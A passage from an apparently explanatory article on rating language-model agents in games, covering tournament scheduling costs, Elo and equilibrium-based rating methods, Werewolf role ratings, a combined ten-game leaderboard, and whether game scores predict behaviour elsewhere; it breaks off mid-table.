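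The developers chose the cubic rule and the targets as practical settings, without calculating the best possible design. They also warn that q is not a true probability. A scheduler that checks the results repeatedly may stop while the weaker model is ahead by luck. In simulated tournaments, the order was wrong for only 0.13% of the pairs with q above 0.95. Those simulations used the same kind of statistical model that the scheduler assumes, so the error rate in real games could be higher.

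### What the scheduler saved

Across the ten games, the models played 147,015 episodes, 61.7% fewer than the 384,200 needed to bring every scheduled pair to its full target. At API prices, this cost $1.44 million instead of $3.81 million. The comparison leaves out 293 pairings that never took place because one of the models had been retired, so they don't inflate the savings. The table shows five of the games, with the cost per episode calculated from the totals.

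| Game | Maximum episodes per pair | Episodes played | Episodes saved | Total cost | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | 200 | 29,932 | 60% | $1,042,330 | $34.82 |
| Chess | 40 | 8,838 | 69% | $72,977 | $8.26 |
| Four in a Row | 80 | 15,256 | 73% | $55,204 | $3.62 |
| Dark Hex | 40 | 12,314 | 57% | $9,554 | $0.78 |
| Bargaining | 80 | 28,326 | 50% | $15,892 | $0.56 |

Poker made up a fifth of the episodes but 72.5% of the cost, because a 100-hand episode takes about 258 calls to each model. At full length, a single pair's poker matches would cost about $7,100 on average, compared with about $320 for chess. The scheduler works within each game separately, so it can't shift money from poker to other games. A tester with a small budget would first have to decide how much of it to spend on poker.

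Savings are also large when new models are added. Adding 16 took 81,636 episodes instead of 223,160 and cost about $639,000 instead of $1.81 million.

### Checking the scheduler on recorded games

To test whether the scheduler gives the same ranking as a full tournament, the researchers needed results for the games it would have skipped. They had these for one earlier chess tournament, in which 18 models had played all 6,120 games of a round-robin. Each time the scheduler selected a pair of models, the researchers gave it that pair's next recorded result. They repeated this process 200 times with each pair's games in a different order.

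| | Scheduler | Same number of games, shared equally |
|---|---|---|
| Average games used | 1,462 | 1,462 |
| Pairs in the same order as in the full tournament | 98.9% | 97.9% |
| Runs with the same top five models | 100% | 54.5% |
| Typical error in the ratings (Elo points) | 36.2 | 34.1 |

The scheduler used 24% of the tournament's games to match the full ranking as closely as an equal split among the pairs did with 60%. But its ratings were slightly less accurate, because it concentrates on close pairs to get their order right and so measures large gaps less well.

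The scheduler also didn't settle first place, which was too close to call even in the full tournament. It reversed the top two models in 77.5% of runs, compared with 47.0% for equal sharing. Ratings depend partly on the mix of opponents, so the scheduler's preference for close matches may have favoured one of the two. A tester who needs to name a winner should therefore play extra games between the leaders and report a tie if the result is still unclear. The replay covers only chess, where the models differ widely in strength, and the savings could reduce accuracy by a different amount in other games.

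### Overcounting in team games

Two of the ten games, Word Association and Coin Game, are played between teams of two, with copies of one model filling both places on a team. The scheduler compared each player with each opponent, so it recorded every match as four results. These results were always identical, so each match provides only one independent piece of evidence.

Counting each result four times roughly halves the standard error. Suppose the difference between two models is 1.2 standard errors when each result is counted once, which gives a confidence of 0.88 and leaves the target at 20 games. With each result counted four times, the scheduler would calculate a difference of about 2.4 standard errors and a confidence of 0.992, and cut the target to 8 games.

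Plomecka and colleagues simulated both ways of counting. With the correct count, savings fell from 79.6% to 69.2% in Word Association and from 75.6% to 62.8% in Coin Game. Errors fell too. Among Word Association pairs with confidence of at least 0.95, the share in the wrong order dropped from 1.68% to 0.26%.

The mistake has little effect on the total savings because the team games are cheap. In the other eight games, the savings were 61.9% of episodes and 62.3% of the cost. Even if every scheduled pair in the team games had played its full allowance, the savings across the suite would have been 53.3% of episodes and 61.0% of the cost. The published ratings count each match once, but they are based on fewer team-game matches than the scheduler should have ordered.

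## Rating agents across roles, teams and different games

A skill rating ranks agents from weakest to strongest, but some sets of results don't fit any such ranking. Suppose one agent always plays rock, another always plays paper and a third always plays scissors. Each always beats one opponent and loses to the other, so Elo and Bradley–Terry give all three the same rating. Those ratings predict even odds in every match, although the winner is always certain.

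Now suppose a second copy of Rock enters. The two Rocks draw with each other. Paper beats both of them and loses only to Scissors, so it scores 67%, against 50% for each Rock and 33% for Scissors. A Bradley–Terry fit puts Paper 92 Elo points above the Rocks and Scissors 92 points below them. It therefore predicts that Paper beats Scissors in 74% of games, but Paper loses all of them. The agents play as they did before, and Paper ranks first only because the field now contains two copies of the agent it beats.

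Near-copies are common in model arenas because companies enter several versions of the same model. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) warn in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that such copies can inflate a rating. They also give a real example of circular results in Go. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version in 70% of games, the second version always beat the program Zen, and Zen beat the first version in 60% of games. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

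A tester can check for circular results before choosing a rating method. For any three agents, Elo can match the win rates exactly only if

ln(p_AB / p_BA) + ln(p_BC / p_CB) + ln(p_CA / p_AC) = 0,

where p_AB is the chance that A beats B. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 70% of games, the sum is 2.54. Measured win rates contain noise, so the sum is rarely exactly zero, and a tester has to ask whether it is larger than chance would explain.

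### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues propose a remedy called Nash averaging. It uses a game in which two people each pick an agent from the list, and the payoff is the margin by which one agent beats the other. In a Nash equilibrium, neither person could do better by changing only their own choice, which may be random. An agent's rating is its average margin against an opponent drawn from the equilibrium mix. If the agents are rock, paper and scissors, both people pick each one a third of the time, and all three are rated zero.

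When the second Rock enters, the two Rocks split Rock's one-third probability equally, so each gets one sixth. Paper still meets a Rock a third of the time and Scissors a third of the time, so its rating stays at zero. Because other equilibria exist, such as those that give the whole third to one Rock, the method always chooses the maximum-entropy equilibrium, which spreads probability most evenly. The ratings are easy to compute because fast methods exist for solving two-player zero-sum games.

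The ratings are harder to interpret than win rates. Suppose A beats B in 60% of games and C in 55%, while B beats C in 90%. A beats both, so the equilibrium consists of A alone, and the other ratings depend only on games against A. C then ranks above B, even though B usually beats C. The method also produces many ties at the top. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to Atari video games in 2018, human players tied with the best agents.

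Nash averaging can also rate agents on a set of tasks, ignoring duplicate tasks as well as duplicate agents. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that testers then cannot give some tasks more weight. A tester who includes three negotiation games because negotiation matters most may not want the method to treat them as one.

### α-Rank

*α-Rank* (2019) rates agents with a model of evolution. Everyone in a population starts with the same agent, and occasionally someone tries a different one. If the new agent does better in their encounters, it usually takes over the population, and otherwise it usually dies out. The parameter α sets how strongly results decide which agent survives. An agent's score is the share of time the population spends using it. In rock, paper, scissors, Paper replaces Rock, Scissors replaces Paper and Rock replaces Scissors, so each agent scores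 0.33.

Adding a second Rock changes these scores. When α is very high, Paper scores 0.4 and each of the others scores 0.2. Two agents can now displace Scissors instead of one, so the population moves away from Scissors twice as fast. α-Rank can therefore handle circular results, but it doesn't prevent copies from changing the scores.

The method also works for games with many players, where each state is a full line-up of agents. *OpenSpiel* (2019) describes it as practical to compute in general games, unlike rankings based on Nash equilibria. But the number of line-ups grows quickly. With 39 models and eight seats, there are 39⁸ line-ups, or more than 5 trillion. *α^α-Rank* (2019) tries to reduce this problem.

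Evaluators also have to choose α. The theory behind the method identifies groups of line-ups that evolution can cycle among but never leave. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) notes that the scores match this theory only as α approaches infinity. At very high values of α, an agent that beats all the others scores almost 1 and the rest almost 0, so the scores barely distinguish second place from last.

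### Voting methods

Voting methods treat each game as a voter that ranks the agents. Suppose three games rank three agents in the order A, B, C, and two games rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C in three of the five games, which makes it the Condorcet winner, an agent that beats every rival in a majority of games. But Bradley–Terry would put B first, because B beats C in all five games and so wins 7 of its 10 comparisons, while A wins 6.

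The Kemeny–Young method chooses the order that contradicts the fewest comparisons. Here, the order A, B, C contradicts four comparisons and B, A, C contradicts five, so A comes first. Finding the best order is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every large case. With 16 agents, there are about 21 trillion possible orders.

*Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) describes a faster approximation. It gives each agent a rating r. For every comparison in which a beats b, it adds a penalty of

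1 / (1 + e^((r_a − r_b)/τ)),

where τ controls how sharply the penalty changes. The penalty is close to 0 if a has a much higher rating than b and close to 1 if it has a much lower one. The total is therefore roughly the number of contradicted comparisons, and software can reduce it by adjusting the ratings in small steps. On 865 sets of rankings from a public archive, the method put at most 4.3% of pairs in a different order from the best ranking, on average. It also came closest to the best ranking, among the methods compared, on 31,049 games of the seven-player game Diplomacy.

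Copies of an agent can still affect the result. With two Rocks, the order Paper, Rock, Rock, Scissors contradicts only one match-up, while every order that starts with another agent contradicts at least two. Kemeny–Young therefore puts Paper first, as Bradley–Terry does. Rankings also leave out the size of a win, and the new ratings don't translate into win probabilities.

Researchers sometimes combine these methods. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses α-Rank to rank 16 candidates within each game, then Soft Condorcet Optimization to combine the rankings from 19 games.

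### Equilibrium ratings

Nash averaging loses its guarantees when the evaluation involves more than two players. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that earlier extensions to more players could not guarantee that adding copies of an agent or task would leave the ratings unchanged. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for tests in which a judge compares two models' answers to the same prompt.

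One way to rate models is to treat the evaluation as a game with three players. The first player, the king, picks a model, the second, the rebel, picks a model to oppose it, and the third picks the prompt. The king's payoff is higher when its model gives the better answer. The rebel's payoff is the opposite of the king's, with a penalty for picking the same model. The third player's payoff is higher when the prompt separates the two models more clearly. Once the software finds an equilibrium, a model's rating is how much the king's payoff would change if the king always picked that model while the others played as before. At an exact equilibrium, no rating is above zero, because the king can't gain by changing its choice.

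Such a game may have many equilibria, and copies of an option can still change the result when the equilibrium with maximum entropy is chosen. If the options are A and three copies of B, the most even mix gives each option a quarter, so B gets three quarters. Liu and colleagues replace ordinary entropy with a measure that counts identical options as one. A and B then get half each, however many copies of B there are.

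In simulations, the rating method also changed what developers would build. New models repeatedly entered, each designed to get the highest possible rating. They specialised in whichever skill was most common in the prompts when Elo was used, but kept a more even range of skills under equilibrium ratings.

One drawback is that finding Nash equilibria for games of this kind is computationally hard in the worst case, so the researchers also offer an easier version in which the players coordinate their choices. Another is that a rating relative to an equilibrium is harder to explain than a win rate, especially when readers can't see which opponents and prompts get the most weight in the equilibrium.

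### Credit within a team

When a team wins, its members share a result but may have contributed very different amounts. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, measures each member's contribution as how much the team's result rises when that member joins, averaged over every order in which the members could join.

Suppose a team in a river-cleaning game has one cleaner and two harvesters. No fruit grows without the cleaner. The cleaner and one harvester earn a total of 60 points, and the full team earns a total of 90.

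| When the cleaner joins | Team's points before | Team's points after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Third | 0 | 90 | 90 |

Each position is equally likely, so the cleaner's Shapley value is (0 + 60 + 90)/3 = 50. The harvesters share the remaining 40 and get 20 each. The cleaner picks no fruit, so its own return is zero, yet it gets more than half the credit.

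To calculate the values, a tester needs results for every possible group of members, which means 8 groups for three agents and 256 for eight. Adding a copy of an agent can also lower that agent's credit. With only one harvester, the cleaner and the harvester would get 30 each, but adding an identical harvester lowers the first one's credit to 20. Many games can't run with an empty seat, and in those a tester can replace a member instead of removing it.

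### Werewolf

Kaggle Game Arena had to account for both roles and teams in Werewolf, a game of hidden identities that models play by talking. Kelly presents it as a test of whether models can detect deception and deceive others. Eight players secretly receive roles: two Werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor and four Villagers. Each night, the Werewolves choose a player to eliminate, the Doctor protects someone, and the Seer learns one player's role. Each day, the survivors talk and vote to remove a suspect. The village wins by removing both Werewolves, and the Werewolves win once they make up half the survivors.

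A model's chance of winning depends on its role as well as its skill. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro play all eight seats in 500 games of Werewolf under the usual rules, and the village won 73.4%. The Seer could reveal itself immediately and rely on the Doctor's protection every night, so the researchers stopped the Doctor from protecting itself, or the same player twice in a row. They also made tied votes remove nobody and rotated the order of speaking and voting. The village's win rate fell to 56.7%, still 13 points higher than that of the equally skilled Werewolves.

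The main evaluation had eight models and 31,472 games. Roles were random, so over this many games, luck in who gets which role mostly evens out. But an overall win rate still weights each role by its number of seats. Half the seats belong to ordinary Villagers and only one in eight to the Seer, so a model can play the Seer badly with little effect on its win rate.

#### Splitting a rating by role

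The researchers adapted the method of Liu and colleagues by replacing the player that picks a prompt with one that picks a role. Two other players each pick a model, and each tries to pick one with a higher win rate in that role than the other's. The player that picks the role gets a higher reward when the two win rates are further apart, so it favours roles that separate the models.

The software then finds a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random draw recommends a choice to each player and no player gains by ignoring the recommendation. Among the possible equilibria, the software picks the one with maximum entropy, which spreads the draw over as many models and roles as possible. A Nash equilibrium might put all the weight on one role, and noise in that role's results would then determine the ranking.

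A model's rating is its average margin over the opponents and roles in this draw, so it is the sum of one contribution from each role. Suppose the draw assigns Werewolf 40% of the time, Seer 30%, Villager 20% and Doctor 10%, and a model's margins in those roles are +5, −4, +1 and 0 points. The contributions are +2.0, −1.2, +0.2 and 0, which add up to a rating of +1.0.

| Model | Equilibrium rating | 95% interval | Elo |
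|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.10% | −0.01% to 0.21% | 151 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.36% | −0.67% to −0.05% | 124 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% | −1.72% to −0.52% | 122 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% | −1.98% to −0.64% | 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% | −4.33% to −3.01% | 96 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23% | −6.05% to −4.41% | 50 |
| Grok 4 | −5.28% | −6.17% to −4.39% | 39 |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% | −7.93% to −5.63% | 0 |

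Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning had negative contributions as the Seer. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that these models struggled to share what they knew without attracting suspicion. The ratings alone don't establish why the models did poorly. They may have investigated the wrong players, for example, or made accusations that others didn't believe. A tester could separate these explanations by giving every Seer the same information and comparing how often the village acts on it. The two Gemini models had positive contributions in every role, and GPT-5 mini had negative ones in every role.

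Elo and two voting methods ranked the eight models in the same order as the equilibrium method. The full results contained no circles, so a single ranking fitted them well. Random samples of only 1,000 games contained about two circles each. A circle in a small tournament may therefore be noise, and playing more games is a better first response than changing the rating method. The benefit of the equilibrium method here was the breakdown by role.

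There are two reasons to be cautious about the method. It uses ordinary maximum entropy, which Liu and colleagues found to be sensitive to copies. It also adjusts for noise by estimating the chance that one model's win rate is really higher than another's, but the published description bases this estimate on how much single games vary. By that formula, a 60% win rate would have only a 56% chance of being higher than a 50% one, however many games the models had played.

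#### Who makes a good teammate

To compare teammates, the researchers replaced one model with another in every group of players sharing a role, and averaged the change in the group's win rate. (The printed formula has the opposite sign from the explanation beside it.) Substituting Gemini 3 Pro improved results in every role, whichever model it replaced. GPT-5 mini and the two Grok models were generally weak teammates.

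They also tried to rank all 28 possible pairs of models, but many pairs were too close to separate. They suggest missing data as one cause, since 368 of the 756 possible comparisons had no results. But 336 of those 368 were between pairs that share a model, which the method excludes. Only 32 of the 420 allowed comparisons were missing, so similar strength is the more likely explanation.

Simpler measures were of little use. Every model scored close to 1.0 on voting success, because players usually agreed on a target during the discussion. A model could get a high score by finding a Werewolf or just by following the others.

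### One rating for ten games

In November 2026, Plomecka and colleagues published a leaderboard that combines ten Game Arena games but leaves out Werewolf. Five are board games in which both players see everything: chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action. Poker, Dark Hex and Bargaining involve hidden information. Word Association and Coin Game are for teams of two.

The software records each episode as a win, a draw or a loss. It weights each result by one divided by the number of results in that game, so every game has the same total weight. Without this step, poker would count more than three times as much as chess because it has far more episodes. The software then fits one Bradley–Terry strength per model to all the weighted results.

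The table shows the first six of the 39 models, with their best and worst places in the separate games.

| Model | Combined rating | 95% interval | Best place | Worst place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 | 416–432 | 1st in six games | 39th in Dots and Boxes |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361 | 354–368 | 2nd in Four in a Row and Word Association | 11th in checkers |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 | 349–364 | 1st in Dots and Boxes | 15th in Coin Game |
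| GPT-6 Astra | 313 | 306–321 | 1st in poker | 18th in Dark Hex |
| GPT-5.5 | 284 | 277–290 | 1st in Coin Game | 16th in Four in a Row |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 278 | 272–285 | 4th in Dots and Boxes | 19th in Dark Hex |

GPT-6 Luna is last with 78 points (69–86). Gemini 4 Carbon's first place is clear, but the intervals for second and third place overlap, as do those for fifth and sixth.

A combined rating can hide a very weak result in one game, as Carbon's results show. Carbon's combined rating is 68 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2's, which predicts that Carbon will score about 60% against that model. Their ratings for Dots and Boxes alone predict that Carbon will score less than 1%. Carbon also used more tokens per turn in that game than any other model, so a tester would want to check the logs for time-outs or cut-off replies before concluding that it plays badly.

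The top three models have not played poker in this data, so their ratings come from nine games. When the researchers refitted the ratings using only the 26 models that had played all ten games, 5 of 325 pairs changed order. That is reassuring about the rest of the table, but it doesn't show where the top three would rank if they played poker.

#### Other ways of combining the games

The researchers compared their ranking with six alternatives.

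| Method | Pairs that change order, of 741 | Largest move, in places |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all results without weights | 20 | 5 |
| Give each pair of models equal weight | 22 | 4 |
| Average the win probabilities fitted in each game | 22 | 3 |
| Average the ranks in each game | 23 | 4 |
| Give each category of game equal weight | 30 | 4 |
| Average the actual win rates in each game | 31 | 4 |

Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, is between 0.916 and 0.946 for the six. The same four models lead under all of them except the one that weights each category equally, where GPT-5.5 moves up to fourth and GPT-6 Astra drops to fifth. The same four also stay on top when any one game is left out.

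The ranking therefore depends little on how the games are combined, but it may depend on which games are in the suite. The five open board games make up half the total weight, and a model that is good at one of them may well be good at others. Such a model would gain an advantage, much as Paper does when a second Rock is added. All six alternatives also start from the same wins, draws and losses, so comparing them can't show whether the conversion to those results was reasonable.

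### Skill profiles

Plomecka and colleagues help explain each model's combined rating with a profile of six skills: planning, tactics, spatial reasoning, reasoning under uncertainty, social reasoning and language. Fifteen AI researchers who study or enjoy games, none of them co-authors of the paper, rated how much each game demands each skill, from 0 to 5. Chess averaged 4.93 for planning and 0.13 for language, while Word Association averaged 1.22 for planning and 4.56 for language.

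For each game, the software calculates a model's average advantage over the others and multiplies it by how much the game demands a given skill. It then averages these products across the games and rescales the results so that the best model scores 1 and the worst scores 0. A model that scores 0 on planning ranks lowest in this group but may still be able to plan.

The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.745, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They skipped games they didn't know, so the number of raters per game varied from 3 to 15. Agreement was 0.81 for chess (15 raters), but 0.44 for Coin Game (3 raters) and 0.34 for Dark Hex (4 raters).

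Agreement about the games doesn't show that the profiles measure the models' skills. All five open board games received high ratings for planning, tactics and spatial reasoning, so the profiles can't separate these skills well. The language score depends mostly on Word Association, since no other game averaged more than 1.14 for language. Claude Opus 5 has no Word Association results in the November data, so its language score comes from games that hardly need language. In Bargaining, the fitting software stopped after one step, which left the ratings at 43% of their proper size. Bargaining therefore has less than half the influence it should have on the profiles, although it is one of the games rated highest for social reasoning.

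The researchers use two models to illustrate the profiles. In the first release, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same combined rating, 247 and 243. Opus scored higher on planning, tactics and spatial reasoning, and it won 54, drew 1 and lost 13 of their games in the four open board games other than chess. It lost all eight of their chess games, although the raters considered chess the most demanding game for planning. A reader would have expected Opus to be the better chess player from its profile, and would have needed the separate results for each game to see that it wasn't.

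### What a win, draw or loss leaves out

Converting every episode to a win, draw or loss puts very different games on one scale, but it discards the size of each result. In poker, winning one chip over 100 hands counts the same as winning thousands. In Game Arena's earlier poker tournament, Grok 4 came third of ten models by average winnings, although it won most of its matches against only three of its nine opponents. It had won heavily against weak players, and those large wins would have counted for less if only wins and losses were recorded.

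The conversion is harder to justify in Bargaining, where both sides can gain. Two players divide a set of books, hats and basketballs, and each has private values for the items. They take turns proposing a division until one accepts the other's offer. Each player then scores the total value of the items it receives, but both score zero if they run out of turns without a deal.

Plomecka and colleagues do not explain how two such scores become a win, a draw or a loss. Under the simplest rule, the player with more points would win and equal scores would be a draw. That rule would treat these invented outcomes as follows.

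| Outcome | Player A's points | Player B's points | Total | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good deal | 8 | 7 | 15 | A wins |
| Poor deal | 3 | 2 | 5 | A wins |
| Even deal | 7 | 7 | 14 | Draw |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | Draw |

Under this rule, Player B would get a better rating by refusing the good deal than by accepting it, because a draw with no points counts for more than a loss with 7. Like the MindGames prisoner's dilemma, the rule would reward finishing ahead rather than earning points. Of the 22 Bargaining games between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 12 were draws. If this is the rule, those draws could be fair agreements or failures to reach any deal. A tester who wants to measure negotiation should also publish each player's average points, the share of games that ended in a deal, and the two players' combined points as a share of the most they could have earned together.

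The two team games also test less cooperation than their format suggests. In Word Association, which is modelled on Codenames, one teammate gives clues and the other guesses the words. In Coin Game, teammates can't send messages, so they have to work out from each other's moves which coins to collect. But both teammates are always copies of the same model, so the ratings measure self-play, not whether a model would understand a different partner.

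A tester could have one model give clues to another, then swap their roles and compare the results with those each model gets when paired with itself. Testing every pair of the 37 models in Word Association would require 666 pairings, but testing only the five highest-rated models would require ten.

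## Whether scores predict behaviour in other games and tasks

Testers often use a score to predict what an agent will do in situations they haven't tested. Melting Pot's scenarios cover unfamiliar partners, but the agent may also face a different game, an altered version of the same game, or a task that isn't a game. A score can predict behaviour in one of these and not in the others.

### From chess to poker

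Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report Kaggle Game Arena's February 2026 results, which include ten models that played both chess and poker. The table leaves out Claude Haiku 4.5, which played only chess.

| Model | Chess rating | Place in chess | Poker winnings (big blinds per 100 hands) | Place in poker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,325 | 1 | −15 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,297 | 2 | +5 | 6 |
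| o3 | 1,009 | 3 | +30 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 4 | +47 | 1 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | 5 | +27 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | 6 | −19 | 9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | 7 | −95 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | 8 | +18 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | 9 | +13 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 10 | −10 | 7 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If d is the difference between a model's two places and n is the number of models,

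ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The squared differences in the table add up to 138, so ρ = 1 − 828/990 = 0.16. With only ten models, the 95% range runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.7, which is too wide to show that chess and poker skill are unrelated.

Some individual reversals are much more certain. Gemini 3 Pro's chess rating predicts a score of about 90% against GPT-5.2, but in poker it won 62 fewer big blinds per 100 hands than GPT-5.2. The two models' 95% intervals are far apart in both games.

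Playing style explains part of the difference. When an opponent raised before any shared cards appeared, Gemini 3 Pro folded its big blind 44% of the time, while GPT-5.2 folded 8%. Folding that often in a two-player game gives away many forced bets. But playing more hands is not enough to win, since GPT-5 mini opened with a raise on 98% of its hands from the button and lost more than any other model. A chess rating also depends heavily on whether a model makes legal moves, which matters much less in poker.

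Eight of the models also played Werewolf, the hidden-role game. Their Werewolf rankings had a rank correlation of 0.62 with their chess rankings and 0.21 with their poker rankings. Newer models' results also vary between games. Gemini 4 Carbon was first in six of the ten games on the November 2026 leaderboard and last in another.

### SocialGym's five families of games

Three games are too few to show which kinds of games produce similar model rankings. He, Zhou and Sap (2026), in *SOCIALGYM*, tested ten models on 22 games in five families. Each game's rules determined the result. The models ranged from Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini. Each model played every role against the others, for a total of 4,588 episodes. The overall rating covers the 18 competitive games.

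| Family | Competitive games | Examples | Rank correlation with overall rating | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff-table games | 4 | Prisoner's dilemma; rock, paper, scissors | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Economic games | 2 | Bargaining, card trading | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| Bluffing games | 4 | Liar's Dice, Coup | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Hidden-role games | 6 | Werewolves, Spyfall | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Social strategy games | 2 | Survivor, Dead Last | 0.85 | 0.55 |

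The researchers estimated each family's reliability by splitting its episodes into random halves, correlating the two rankings and adjusting the result to the full number of episodes. If a family's ranking differed from the overall rating only by chance, its correlation with that rating would be close to the square root of its reliability. For bluffing games that would be √0.90, or 0.95, but the actual correlation is 0.47. The correlations for payoff-table and economic games are also well below the values expected from their reliability, so the differences in ranking for all three families are not just due to chance.

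Ratings in the hidden-role games have a correlation of 0.96 with the overall rating, partly because these games supply 43% of the episodes behind it. To check this, the researchers averaged the five family ratings with equal weight, and again got 0.96. But hidden-role ratings are more spread out (857 to 1,139) than bluffing ratings (954 to 1,082), so the hidden-role games still have more influence on that average. Averaging each model's ranks in the five families instead of its ratings lowers the correlation to about 0.83.

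#### What the reordering means

A game family can rank models reliably without measuring much skill. Qwen3-1.7B came last overall but first in three games. One was Sheriff of Nottingham, in which merchants carry bags past a sheriff and may offer a bribe to avoid a search. As sheriff, Qwen3-1.7B searched 84% of the bags that came with a bribe and 79% of the rest. Searching most bags worked well because 85% of the bribed bags held contraband. GPT-5 mini usually took the bribe, which earned it more gold than a search but let the merchant gain even more.

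In Insider, players find a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions, then try to identify the one player who knew it all along. Qwen3-1.7B's win in this game is stranger, because its questions were so poor that they helped its team catch the insider. The insider had to name the word in 80% of the model's games, which gave the insider away. The model's team caught the insider in 76% of the games in which someone found the word. GPT-5 mini's team asked good questions and caught the insider in only 26% of such games.

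In the hidden-role games, the median model rated 205 points above a player that moves at random, but the gap was only 32 points in the bluffing games and 10 in the payoff-table games. The small gaps are partly due to the games, since nobody can reliably beat random play at rock, paper, scissors. Where models barely beat random play, their ranking may reflect fixed habits more than strategic ability.

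A model's score on one side of a game doesn't always predict its score on the other side either. In Resistance, a team tries to keep hidden spies off its missions. GPT-5 mini had the highest rating of the ten models when playing for the team (1,296) but ranked in the middle as a spy (1,076).

#### Whether lessons carry over

The researchers also tested whether experience in one game helps in another. They had GPT-5 mini play ten games against itself, read the records and write strategy notes, which they added to its prompt in later games. Notes from the same game raised its rating by 51 points on average (95% interval 16 to 90), mostly because of Werewolves, where its win rate as a werewolf rose from 37% to 67%. Notes drawn only from other games did not measurably help GPT-5 mini, whose rating changed by −13 points (−51 to 24), and they lowered Qwen3-32B's rating by 45 points.

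#### Counting a behaviour instead of wins

A count of one behaviour can predict a model's results on another test better than its overall game rating does. In Chameleon, players give clues to show that they know a secret word, while one player who doesn't know it tries to blend in. The share of games in which a model kept the word out of its clues correlated at 0.76 with its score on PrivacyLens, which tests whether models reveal private information when they shouldn't, while the overall game rating correlated at only 0.28. A similar count from Spyfall correlated with PrivacyLens at 0.65.

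Results for a second privacy test, ConfAIde, were less clear. Its correlation with the Chameleon count was −0.32 under the standard scoring and 0.37 when the researchers scored only the reply the model wrote for its character. With only ten models, all of these correlations are imprecise. Still, counting leaks seems a better way to judge whether an agent will keep a secret than checking its win rate.

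### Altering a familiar game

A model may do well in a game because it can work out good moves or because it has memorised them. A tester can find out which by changing the game so that memorised moves help less but the reasoning required stays the same.

Game Arena's chess variant with set openings differs only mildly from ordinary chess, and the two rankings have a correlation of 0.99. But the openings are among the most popular, so models have probably seen all of them many times. The correlation therefore doesn't show how the models would cope with positions they have never seen.

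Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, went further. They used 500 positions of each of three kinds:

- familiar positions, each of which appears at least 1,000 times in a database of master games;
- positions reached by 20 random moves from the start, none of which appears in that database;
- positions with the two kings and up to ten other pieces a side on random squares, which would hardly ever arise in a real game.

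Each model was asked for the best move, and a strong chess program was used to measure how much worse the chosen move was than the best one. Every model did worse as the positions became less familiar. In the scattered positions, models with little or no reasoning chose moves no better than random legal ones. Illegal moves also became much more common, although the rules are the same in every position.

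Reasoning helped, but less per token in unfamiliar positions. The tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash used the lowest reasoning settings, so they don't show what those models could do with more reasoning. Scattered pieces may also make legal moves harder to find for reasons unrelated to memory, such as more open lines of attack. The middle group is closer to match play, where players leave known positions after a few moves.

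#### New payoff tables

Payoff-table games are easier to alter precisely. If a tester doubles every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma and adds 10, the values 3, 0, 5 and 1 become 16, 10, 20 and 12. Defecting is still the better reply to either choice by the other player, so a model that works out its best reply should play as before. Swapping the rows or columns shouldn't matter either, as long as the labels move with them.

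*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) reports that models solve textbook games perfectly but do much worse on newly generated payoff tables, which they could not have memorised. A test made only of famous games would not have revealed this gap. Showing the models worked examples made them do worse. Training on new tables produced models whose answers hardly changed when the researchers reordered the actions or rescaled the payoffs. Training could therefore reduce the gap.

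*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that play in prisoner's dilemma tournaments shows reasoning. The models faced opponents that no earlier tournament had included, some of which chose partly at random, and the models' written explanations changed as they noticed patterns. New opponents rule out a memorised list of moves but not a memorised strategy, because tit for tat also responds to every new opponent, simply by copying its last move. The explanations are stronger evidence of reasoning when they predict a choice that a simple known strategy would not make.

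#### The same payoffs in different words

Changing only the wording of a prompt tests whether a measured tendency comes from the model or from the prompt. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* reports a ten-round prisoner's dilemma between two copies of a model, with 30 runs for each version of the prompt. The versions differed in the format of the character description, the framing of the game, or the way earlier rounds were presented. The table gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points.

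| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the character description | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Framing of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
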